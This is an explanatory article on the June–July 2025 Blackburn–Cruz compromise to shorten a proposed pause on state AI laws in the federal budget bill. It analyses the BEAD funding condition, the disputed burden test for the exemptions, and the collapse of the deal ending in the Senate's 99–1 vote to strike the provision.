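# The Blackburn–Cruz five-year AI moratorium compromise and its collapse, June–July 2025

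## How a pause on state AI laws came to be in a budget bill

In the last weekend of June 2025, two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed to shorten a proposed ten-year pause on state artificial intelligence laws to five years and to exempt state laws on matters such as online child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that Blackburn announced the compromise on Sunday 29 June. She withdrew her support about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision from the budget bill.

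The budget bill was the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures, and most of it had nothing to do with AI. Congress had no comprehensive AI law, but 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures in 2025 by late June, according to a count that Axios cited. Technology companies wanted Congress to override, or "preempt," such laws so that they would not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. A budget bill was an odd place to do this, which explains much of what happened in June.

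### A ban in the House, a condition in the Senate

The House bill would have directly barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years, with a few exceptions. The ban shared a section with $500 million that the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) gave to the federal Department of Commerce to modernize information technology, but it applied to states whether or not they accepted money. Shortly before the vote, the drafters limited the ban to AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported.

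The ban faced a procedural problem in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs sixty votes there to overcome a filibuster, and the Republicans did not have sixty. They were using reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they do not affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to another policy purpose. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions comply. An unconditional order to the states to stop enforcing their AI laws neither spends nor raises money, so it was unlikely to survive.

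Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the order into a condition on federal money. States could still legally enforce their AI laws, but they would lose a grant if they did. He attached the condition to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend high-speed internet to places that lack it. The committee's first version, released on 5 June, put $500 million for AI infrastructure into BEAD. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) describes it as making a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules.

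Iskandar Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the two designs that same week. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) concluded that the mechanisms differed but that both would discourage state regulation and could have similar effects on existing laws. How similar the effects would be depends on how much money a state would lose by refusing the pause, which became the main dispute that month.

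MacDonough approved a revised version over the weekend of 21–22 June. By then the "moratorium" had been renamed a "temporary pause". Democratic committee staff told Axios (2025) that the provision got through because individual parts of it now had an official cost estimate showing a small effect on the budget. Other people familiar with the review partly credited a new $25 million set-aside for purchasing agreements.

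### What a state would have had to give up

The text the Senate Commerce Committee published on 25 June amended the statute that governs BEAD. It added the $500 million to the program and allowed BEAD money to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. It set aside $25 million of the new sum for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to negotiate bulk discounts on AI equipment and services for the companies that would build with the grants.

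Subsection (p) barred the government from committing the section's money to any state that did not comply with subsection (q), which contained the pause. A state that received money after the bill became law could not enforce any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years from that date. Its legislature could still pass new AI laws, but it would have little reason to, because the state could not enforce them during the pause.

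The text defined "automated decision systems" broadly, as any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation meant to influence or replace a human decision. That definition covers a good deal of software besides chatbots. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the provision could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and of the models behind utility rates.

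The Senate's pause exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and generally applicable laws, which bind everyone alike, such as a ban on fraud. It dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025) gave the example of an Alabama law that makes it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated campaign material in order to mislead voters. Alabama could have enforced that law under the House ban, but not if it were subject to the Senate's pause.

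### $500 million or $42.45 billion

In a press release of 25 June, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's committee called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". In his view, a state that did not take the $500 million could go on enforcing its AI laws. Asked whether such a state would still get its broadband money, Cruz's office replied that the government had already obligated (formally committed) all the existing BEAD funds, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition covered only the new, unobligated $500 million. Subsection (q) supports him, since it bound states to which money is "obligated on or after the date of enactment". If the old money was already obligated, only new money could trigger the pause.

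Cantwell read the same pages and found what she called a backdoor to the whole program. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, relied on four pieces of the text:

- Subsection (p) covered money made available under "this section", and the section was the entire BEAD statute, not the one paragraph that held the $500 million.
- It also covered money obligated to "any other subgrantee". Subgrantees are the internet providers and contractors who build the networks. Washington had committed funds to the states, but the states had not yet committed any to subgrantees.
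- A new clause let NTIA "deobligate" a state's grant, that is, cancel the commitment, if the state did not comply with the pause.
- Every state had to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports, whether or not it wanted any of the new money.

Her memo used Utah as an example. The state had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not pass its $317 million to builders until it certified that it was observing the pause. NTIA could cancel the grant, then offer it again with the pause as a condition. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had accepted. A new appropriation equal to 1.2 percent of the program would thus extend the condition to all of the program's funding.

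A state that took no new money, however, arguably fell outside subsection (q) altogether, and could then truthfully certify its compliance while enforcing all its AI laws. But NTIA would judge the certification. The Center for American Progress made this point in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), and added that NTIA would hardly need to claw back any money. Nearly all of it had not yet been paid out, and each state needed federal approval of its final spending plan before it could build, so the agency could hold up that approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, made the worry more plausible when he posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional program could do only if every state joined.

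MacDonough, the parliamentarian, also seems to have had doubts. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of 25 June, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that the provision needed a rewrite. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the problem was that the text did not make clear which money was tied to the pause (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Cruz's office would not discuss the conversation. On Friday 27 June MacDonough affirmed that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, and new bill text came out. The Center for American Progress, which had made the $42.45 billion argument at length, then added a note to its article saying that the new draft addressed nearly every problem it had raised. One doubt remained, about a phrase that described the $500 million as coming "in addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program".

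By the time Blackburn and Cruz made their deal, most of the textual support for the larger figure was gone, but Cantwell kept making the claim on different grounds. On 30 June her office argued that the compromise would let Lutnick fold the $500 million into a new allocation of BEAD funds, then refuse to approve the broadband plan of any state that did not accept it. This argument relied more on how Lutnick might use his discretion than on what the text required. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong" because taking the money was voluntary and only a state that took it could have BEAD funding rescinded. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) described the language in much the same way, with Commerce able to deobligate a state's money if the state had received some of the new funding and then broken the pause.

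Even under Cruz's version, a state would face an awkward choice. If NTIA divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah would get less than $4 million. If the power to deobligate reached a state's whole allocation, Utah would, by accepting that money, risk losing $317 million if it ever enforced a law that the agency considered an AI regulation. A cautious state would probably decline the new money, and in that case the pause would have bound far fewer states than either side suggested.

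### Who opposed the pause before the deal

Blackburn had objected to the moratorium since May, citing the protections in her home state of Tennessee. In 2024 the state had enacted the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice and likeness, including against imitation by AI, and gives musicians and other artists a way to act against unauthorized copies. At a Senate hearing on deepfakes, she said that Tennessee needed such protections and that until Congress passed a preemptive law of its own, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things". She objected to pausing state laws before a federal law was in place, but did not oppose federal preemption as such.

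On 18 June Blackburn joined Cantwell at an online press briefing with two state attorneys general, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, and Nick Brown of Washington, a Democrat. Blackburn again defended the ELVIS Act, and Skrmetti warned that a ten-year pause would leave consumers "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". The speakers were less cautious about Tennessee's law than the Senate Commerce Committee's release for the briefing, *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, which listed protections for performers against AI copies among the laws that the pause would "possibly" preempt. Blackburn also objected to the procedure. "This is not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills," she said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). She argued that the Senate language would undermine state laws on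 children's online safety and consumer privacy as well, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all fifty states also opposed the pause. In the Washington Post, Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, asked Congress to strip it from the bill. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia promised to vote against it if it came back with the pause included. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri offered to sponsor an amendment removing the pause. He told Axios that narrowing the text might help, but asked, "why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate."

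Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to remove the pause, opponents would need four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to take it out. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin told The Hill that he also opposed it (*Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*), which brought the declared Republican opponents to exactly four. Cruz set out to win over Blackburn. After a committee hearing on 25 June he called out to her, and the two spent about twenty minutes in a side room. She declined to tell a reporter what they had discussed. Four days later she announced the compromise. By Monday afternoon, with the Senate already voting on amendments, Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) described Republicans as closer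 to keeping the pause in the bill.

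## What the five-year text exempted, and whether the exemptions would have held

Blackburn and Cruz submitted their compromise as amendment 2602 on 29 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). It cut the pause from ten years to five and rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws. The new exemption listed the kinds of law that Blackburn cared about, but covered them only if they did not burden AI too heavily. Within hours, lawyers were arguing that this condition cancelled the exemption for the listed laws.

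### The wording in the Congressional Record

The official text is in the Congressional Record (2025). As before, the pause spared laws that make AI easier to deploy. It also spared any law that puts no substantive requirement on AI systems, whether on their design, data handling, liability, taxes or anything else. A law that did impose such a requirement was exempt only if it was federal law or "a generally applicable law or regulation". The compromise gave these examples of generally applicable law:

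- laws against unfair or deceptive business practices
- laws on children's safety online
- laws on child sexual abuse material
- rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their identity
- laws protecting someone's name, image, voice or likeness, along with the documentation necessary to enforce them
- common law, the rules that judges have built up through past decisions, including the rules on negligence

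The burden test directly follows the last example. The clause reads "or a body of common law, that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," then refers to AI and ends "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation".

People arguing about this sentence were not always reading the same version. A release from Cantwell's office, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, left out the comma after "common law". Without it, the test seems to apply only to common law, a reading that would have hurt Cantwell's case. The law firm Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) quotes a version with "such as a body of common law" at the end, after the test, and does not identify the draft.

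The meaning of "generally applicable" was unsettled, although some cases are clear. The Cato Institute gives the example of courts sanctioning lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented, which they do under ordinary rules of professional conduct. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) looked for court decisions that might settle less clear cases. He found little agreement and expected different courts to reach different answers.

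### The argument that the named laws were not protected

The most careful attack on the amendment appeared at 9:55 on the evening of 29 June. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argued as follows:

1. The burden test applies to every kind of law on the list, and not just to common law.
2. Laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act fall almost entirely on AI, so the burden they place on it is disproportionate.
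3. The laws that Blackburn wanted to save would therefore fail the test, and the pause would cover them.

Courts often presume that a qualifier at the end of a list applies only to the last item. On that reading, only common law has to pass the burden test, and a law on children's online safety is exempt because the amendment names it. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma was strong evidence against this reading. They also thought it made little sense to single out common law for the test, since such general rules are unlikely to burden AI more than anything else.

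The undue-burden test probably covered the whole list, and the structure of the sentence also supports that reading. Commas set off the examples, from "such as" to "common law". Without them, the exemption is for a generally applicable law or regulation that may address AI without undue burden. The closing words also refer to the purposes of "the law or regulation", repeating the phrase that opens the exemption, and few people would call common law a regulation. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) read the test that way, as did a news report in Insurance Journal (2025). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* was more reassuring, describing the named kinds of law as "explicitly permitted".

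It is harder to tell whether the ELVIS Act would have failed the test. Arnold and Bullock argued that AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect. The privacy group EPIC (2025) argued more broadly that many laws that protect people from AI necessarily burden it. A coalition of more than 130 organizations agreed, arguing that many of these laws burden AI systems "by design" because states wrote them in response to algorithms and AI. Cantwell's office reprinted the coalition's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

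The wording of the ELVIS Act is more neutral than this suggests. As Bullock later pointed out, it bans copying an artist's voice by any technological means, although Tennessee plainly passed it because AI had made the copies so much better. The act would look disproportionate if a court compared its burden on AI with its burden on other technologies, because few of them can clone a voice convincingly. But it would look reasonable if the court weighed that burden against the law's purpose of giving people control over their own voices, since a ban on unauthorized copies is close to the least a state could do to achieve that.

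The amendment offers some support for comparing a law's burden with its purpose, since it lets a law address AI in order to carry out its "broader underlying purposes". Courts are also reluctant to read a statute in a way that excludes its own examples, and this one names voice and likeness. But the test rules out burdens that are undue *or* disproportionate. If "undue" already covers burdens that a law does not need, "disproportionate" should add something, most obviously treating AI worse than other technologies. Some of the listed laws would still pass easily on that reading, such as a publicity law written with photographs and advertisements in mind.

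Arnold and Bullock thought the "most likely outcome" was that the laws Blackburn cared about would go unprotected. That seems somewhat too confident, given how well the purpose-based reading fits the rest of the clause. Their prediction that companies would go to court over the question, whatever the right answer, was more convincing. A separate memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), explains how. The pause provided that states may not "enforce" certain laws, and courts have let private companies rely on similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act to block state rules. An AI company that expected a state to sue could ask a federal court to declare the law unenforceable. A company that a state had already sued could raise the pause as a defense. Even a state that eventually won might spend much of the five years litigating.

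### The case for the compromise

*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, gave the fullest defense of the wording. It argued that the list of exemptions changed nothing of substance because the pause had always exempted generally applicable law, in which R Street included civil rights law, product recalls, common-law remedies and consumer protection generally. On this view, the compromise merely named a few members of that category for senators who wanted them listed explicitly.

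R Street knew of the worry about the burden test and rejected it. It expected the opposite problem, that states and cities would "contort" the exemption to pass laws that regulate AI without mentioning it. It also defended naming only a few kinds of law, arguing that a bill that tried to list every exemption would invite each interest group to ask for another, and the fight could go on until nothing passed. R Street thought the country needed the pause because a patchwork of state rules would hold back American firms competing with China. It called five years "still a good start" and said Congress could use the time to work out a policy with the states. It conceded that many hard questions about enforcement remained.

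This is a reasonable explanation of why someone might draft the exemption loosely, but it does little to show that the exemption would have covered the ELVIS Act. R Street did not explain what the burden test was for if it did not limit the exemption. Its worry about disguised AI laws suggests that the test was there to catch laws that states had written for AI but worded neutrally, and Tennessee's law fits that description rather well. If the list only clarified an existing exemption, Blackburn had gained very little from it, because she was concerned that the existing exemption might not cover Tennessee's law.

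### Who would have to prove what

Cantwell, who opposed the text, argued that states, school districts, parents and consumers would have to "prove" that a law did not unduly burden a technology company. The opposing coalition of 130 groups likewise claimed that the amendment "requires states to prove" this.

The amendment did not require states to prove that their laws were exempt. A state that took the new money only had to certify that it was observing the pause. Certifying is much easier than proving, although an official signing the form might have wanted a legal opinion first. In court, a company challenging a state law would normally have to show that federal law overrides it. But a party that relies on an exception to a ban often has to show that the exception applies, and a judge might have treated the burden test as an exception and made the state prove that its law qualified.

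The labor federation AFL-CIO, also quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee release, called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version in a big way". It argued that even long-standing common law would be unenforceable against AI if it created an undue burden for technology companies. This objection applies under either reading of the disputed comma, because common law is the last item on the list and has to pass the undue-burden test whether the test covers the whole list or only that item.

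According to Arnold and Bullock, the earlier draft exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test, which would make the AFL-CIO right that common law faced a new condition. But Orrick quotes a version that pairs the burden test with common law and does not show the other examples. If that version came from an earlier draft, the test was not new.

An early House text, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, had also put a condition on general laws, exempting their requirements only if they applied "in the same manner" to non-AI systems with comparable functions. The committee memo called this condition impossible, since AI usually replaces a person rather than a comparable machine. R Street Institute, in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, thought the text would leave ordinary consumer protection law in place.

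The practical danger to common law was probably smaller than the AFL-CIO suggested because, as Arnold and Bullock argued, rules that apply to everyone rarely single out AI. They were more concerned about statutes on facial recognition and data protection. Those laws might have counted as generally applicable under the underlying text and then failed the burden test, because AI systems do so much of what the laws regulate. Voice and likeness laws, however, gained a stronger claim to being generally applicable. The compromise was therefore worse than the underlying text for some laws and better for others, and its moratorium would have lasted half as long.

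### Five laws under the burden test

The table applies the competing readings to five kinds of state law, assuming the state had accepted the new money. The results are estimates, since no court interpreted the text.

| State law | Test covers only common law | Test covers the whole list; AI compared with other technologies | Test covers the whole list; burden compared with the law's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
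| ELVIS Act | Exempt | Probably paused | Probably exempt |
| Law on AI-made child abuse images | Probably exempt | At risk where it regulates AI tools | Probably exempt |
| Negligence suit over a recommendation algorithm | Must still pass the test | Probably exempt | Probably exempt, depending on the remedy |
| Old robocall law, used against an AI dialer | Uncertain | Probably paused | Uncertain |
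| Colorado's AI Act | Paused | Paused | Paused |

**The ELVIS Act** was safe if the "disproportionate" test covered only common law, because the amendment lists laws on a person's voice among its exemptions. Otherwise, the act's fate depended on what "disproportionate" means. The target of a lawsuit might also matter. A claim against someone who releases a fake recording regulates that person's conduct, while a claim against the company that made the cloning software looks much more like civil liability for an AI system.

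**Laws on AI-made child abuse images** could not rely on the House bill's exception for criminal penalties, which the compromise did not restore. A state could still argue that a ban on making or possessing the images places requirements on people rather than AI systems, and so would not need a listed exemption. That argument would not work for a law that made developers test their image generators or held them liable for the results. Such a law would need the exemption for child sexual abuse material, and if it applied only to AI, it may fail a test that compares its burden on AI with the burden on other technologies. If the test instead compares the burden with the law's purpose, the burden would be hard to call undue.

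Cantwell's examples included a suit over TikTok's recommendation algorithm by the families of children who died attempting viral challenges. If a suit like that rests on negligence, it belongs to what Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls society's "most general legal mechanism" for governing serious risks of physical injury. The duty to take reasonable care applies to a carmaker as much as to a social media company, so it hardly singles out AI. The company could still argue that the remedy was undue, for instance if a ruling would force it to rebuild its feed.

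It is also unclear whether the pause covered such suits, because it barred states from enforcing laws, and here a family is suing. The committee argued in its memo on the House text that Supreme Court decisions treat common-law claims as a form of regulation, but that does not settle whether a state "enforces" its law by letting its courts hear a private case.

**Robocall laws** have restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing in Arkansas since 1981 and in Louisiana since 1991. Cantwell's office argued that the compromise would preempt these laws because they treat automatic dialers differently from people who dial by hand, and so are not generally applicable. The office assumed that any machine that dials without a human is AI. The amendment's definition of an automated decision system is narrower and covers only processes derived from AI or some kind of data analysis. A machine that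 works through a list of numbers and plays a recording probably does not qualify, so states could keep enforcing these laws against it.

A modern dialer that uses a model to choose whom to call, and when, probably qualifies. The state could then argue that its robocall law concerns unfair or deceptive practices, which are on the list, or that the law is generally applicable because it covers every automatic dialer, with or without AI. Neither argument is certain to succeed. If a court compared automated callers with human ones, the law would look disproportionate because its purpose is to burden automated calls.

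**Colorado's AI Act** would clearly not have qualified for the exemption. The act, due to take effect in February 2026, requires those who develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Because it regulates AI by name, it is not generally applicable, and the burden test would not have come into play. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* gives the act as an example of the patchwork that the pause was meant to curtail. Colorado's ordinary civil rights law would probably have remained in force. Under it, the state could have taken action against an employer whose software rejected applicants because of their race, but it could not have used the AI Act to make the software's developer guard against that beforehand.

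## Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99–1 vote

Blackburn had planned to offer an amendment removing the pause from the bill, but she dropped the plan once she had a deal with Cruz (Axios, 2025). She announced the deal on Sunday 29 June, and Politico obtained and published the draft text the same day, according to *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’* (Gross, 2025). Blackburn may have wanted more from Cruz than the exemptions. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts Politico's report that she also expected the deal to improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make technology companies protect children from harmful material.

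### Monday 30 June

Opponents had one night to read the text before the Senate began its vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill, at about 9:30 on Monday morning. Cantwell's staff gathered the reactions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the language "without our input" and released it late the night before. The complaint was awkward for Blackburn, who had presented the deal as a way to protect children.

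Some of the criticism concerned the burden test. Transformer reported that advocacy groups passed Arnold and Bullock's Sunday-night analysis of it to Senate leaders. The coalition of more than 130 organizations made a similar argument. But many groups opposed any pause, whatever it exempted. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, with over 40,000 workers, wanted states to stay free to protect jobs in ports, warehouses and hospitals from automation, a concern that a better-drafted child-safety exemption would not have addressed. The Writers Guild of America East told people to call their senators and demand the pause's removal. The National Conference of State Legislatures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, rejected the idea outright. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) also lists civil rights and faith-based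 groups among the opponents.

The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported the pause. It was the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). During the day, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the pause, but they did not seem to have the votes while Blackburn sided with Cruz.

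Most of the known times for Monday come from Tina Nguyen's reconstruction in The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. She relied heavily on two men who had campaigned against the deal and were pleased to take credit for its failure: Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts *War Room*.

Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for airtime. Bannon disliked the pause, but he had assumed populist conservatives could accept the compromise if Blackburn did. Davis told him it was "actually worse than the original". The two spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" for technology companies, and Davis later said 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. After Davis's morning appearance, Bannon spoke to Blackburn, promised her his audience's support and told her not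 to think she had to compromise.

By 2 p.m. a lobbyist with Republican connections had heard that Blackburn would offer an amendment to remove the pause. At around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had withdrawn from the deal, although a Republican aide was telling reporters that she still supported it. She confirmed her withdrawal at 8 p.m. in a statement that called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". When Axios asked whether she and Cruz were negotiating further changes, her spokesperson replied that she now supported removing the provision.

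At 9 p.m. Blackburn filed amendment 2814, which would strike the moratorium, with Cantwell. Markey and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes it as the same amendment Cantwell had already introduced with Markey. Cruz had not given up, and told a reporter at about 10 p.m. that "the night is young."

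### The exchange on the Senate floor

The vote came after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, according to the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The exchange appears late in the Congressional Record (2025) for Monday 30 June because the sitting ran through the night. Majority Leader Thune had obtained the Senate's consent to take up six amendments in order, with the compromise first and the amendment to strike the moratorium second.

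Cruz called up the compromise and then explained why it had collapsed. He said it had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier, and that President Trump had told him "last night" that it was "a terrific agreement". But "outside interests" had opposed it, he said, and "the other side backed out". He added that "in this body, your word is your currency", a clear rebuke to Blackburn.

He then withdrew the compromise. Because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he suggested that the Senate adopt the strike amendment by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted.

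Blackburn answered that "there were problems with the language in this amendment". She regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise to protect the governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had raised concerns. She said states had passed laws on AI while Congress had not. She thanked Cruz for his work and asked for a recorded vote. The Senate adopted the amendment to strike the moratorium 99–1 (Record Vote 363). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

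The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium, though press accounts differ on its length. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) gave it as ten years, while Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* described the final provision as a five-year freeze. The compromise would have replaced section 40012 of the bill with a five-year version, but the Congressional Record shows that Cruz withdrew it before Blackburn offered her amendment, which read "Strike section 40012." The section therefore still contained the ten-year pause when senators voted to remove it, and they never voted on the five-year compromise.

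### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Blackburn blamed the wording while Cruz blamed outside interests, and the two explanations are compatible. The wording did not change between Sunday and Monday, but in that time lawyers and advocacy groups read it, and many concluded that it would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Their reading was open to dispute, but she had good reason to worry about it.

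Blackburn objected to more than the wording, though. In her Monday statement, she also said that until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The deal she had accepted on Sunday did not meet that condition, and neither would any other pause that began before those laws passed. By Monday evening she had returned to the position she held before the negotiation, and Cruz could not have won her back by redrafting the burden test.

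Cruz was right that people outside the Senate helped to end the deal, but it is hard to see how those he named could have moved a conservative senator from Tennessee. He listed "Communist China", three Democratic politicians (Gavin Newsom, Karen Bass and Zohran Mamdani), the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups". Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who opposed the pause. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Blackburn had mentioned state officials on the floor, and she cited the attorneys general and Republican governors again in a later article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*.

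Bannon and Davis's influence is less clear. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, endorsed this account. Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to back out. Transformer gives much of the credit to AI safety organizations such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, while Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup (2025) that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups had been key.

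Several of these people were praising their own side, and the timing gives little help in judging between their claims, because the phone calls, the legal analysis and the public statements all came within the same day. Bannon was clearly in touch with Blackburn, since he announced her decision two hours before she did, but she may have made it for other reasons.

### Would the deal have "passed easily"?

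Cruz said the deal "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. The 47 senators on the Democratic side still needed four Republicans to remove the pause. With only three, the vote would be tied, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it.

The opponents appeared to have four Republican votes even without Blackburn. Reason reported that Rand Paul opposed the pause as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. On Monday afternoon, Gross wrote that Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas were expected to vote against it. With all four votes, the opponents could have removed the five-year version 51 to 49.

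The four might not have held firm, since they had taken their positions while the pause was still ten years long. Hawley's office did not tell Communications Daily on Monday whether he would still try to remove it. If one of the four had accepted the compromise, the attempt to remove the pause would probably have failed on a tie. Nguyen thought Cruz seemed to have enough votes that morning, even if he lost Hawley and Paul. The pause could well have survived, but only narrowly.

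Cruz may have meant only that the Senate would have adopted the compromise as an amendment, which is a more plausible claim. If senators had rejected it, the ten-year pause would have stayed in the bill. Even a firm opponent therefore had a reason to vote for the five-year version, and could then vote to remove the whole section.

Once Blackburn changed sides, the opponents had six Republicans (Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Moran and Collins), two more than they needed. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also became a cosponsor of the strike amendment, according to a later page of the Congressional Record. The entry doesn't include a time, so she may have joined after the outcome was clear.

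A public endorsement from Trump might still have brought some of them back. Supporters of the pause hoped for one, and Nguyen describes a rumor that it would come at 1 a.m., but it never did. Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Cruz's report of Trump's private approval is believable, since the Associated Press also wrote that the White House had backed the provision at first. But hesitant Republicans could not cite private approval to constituents who called. After the bill passed without the pause, the White House said Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's version.

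### What the 99 votes measured

The moratorium had effectively lost before the Senate voted. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and recommended the amendment to strike the moratorium, which he then voted for. A Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have defied 17 Republican governors to defend a provision that its author had abandoned.

Republican leaders also had a reason to give up the pause. They did not yet have the votes to pass the bill, and at 3:30 that morning Thune was still trying to win over Murkowski on food assistance, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Some conservative Republicans had been uneasy about voting for the bill with the AI provision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so dropping it removed one obstacle to passage.

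The populist campaign may have been important in getting the first few Republicans to oppose the pause, but most of the others joined when their votes could no longer change the result. Nguyen therefore reads too much into the 52 Republican votes in calling them "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital". A better measure of opposition is the 47 senators on the Democratic side plus the six or seven Republicans who had come out against the pause, a narrow majority of 53 or 54 votes.

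Even those senators had different objections. Transformer argued that Blackburn had been willing to accept a pause when she thought it spared laws on children and creators, and that a pause limited to laws on extreme AI risks would probably have passed. Blackburn's behavior on Sunday supports this, but Paul and Hawley had broader objections. A narrower pause would probably have lost fewer Republicans, but perhaps still too many to pass.

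The vote was recorded as 99–1 only because Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote. If she had accepted Cruz's suggestion, the moratorium would still have been removed, but there would be no list of how each senator voted. She did not explain her request on the floor. As a result of the recorded vote, almost every senator who might later support a similar moratorium was on record as voting to remove this one.

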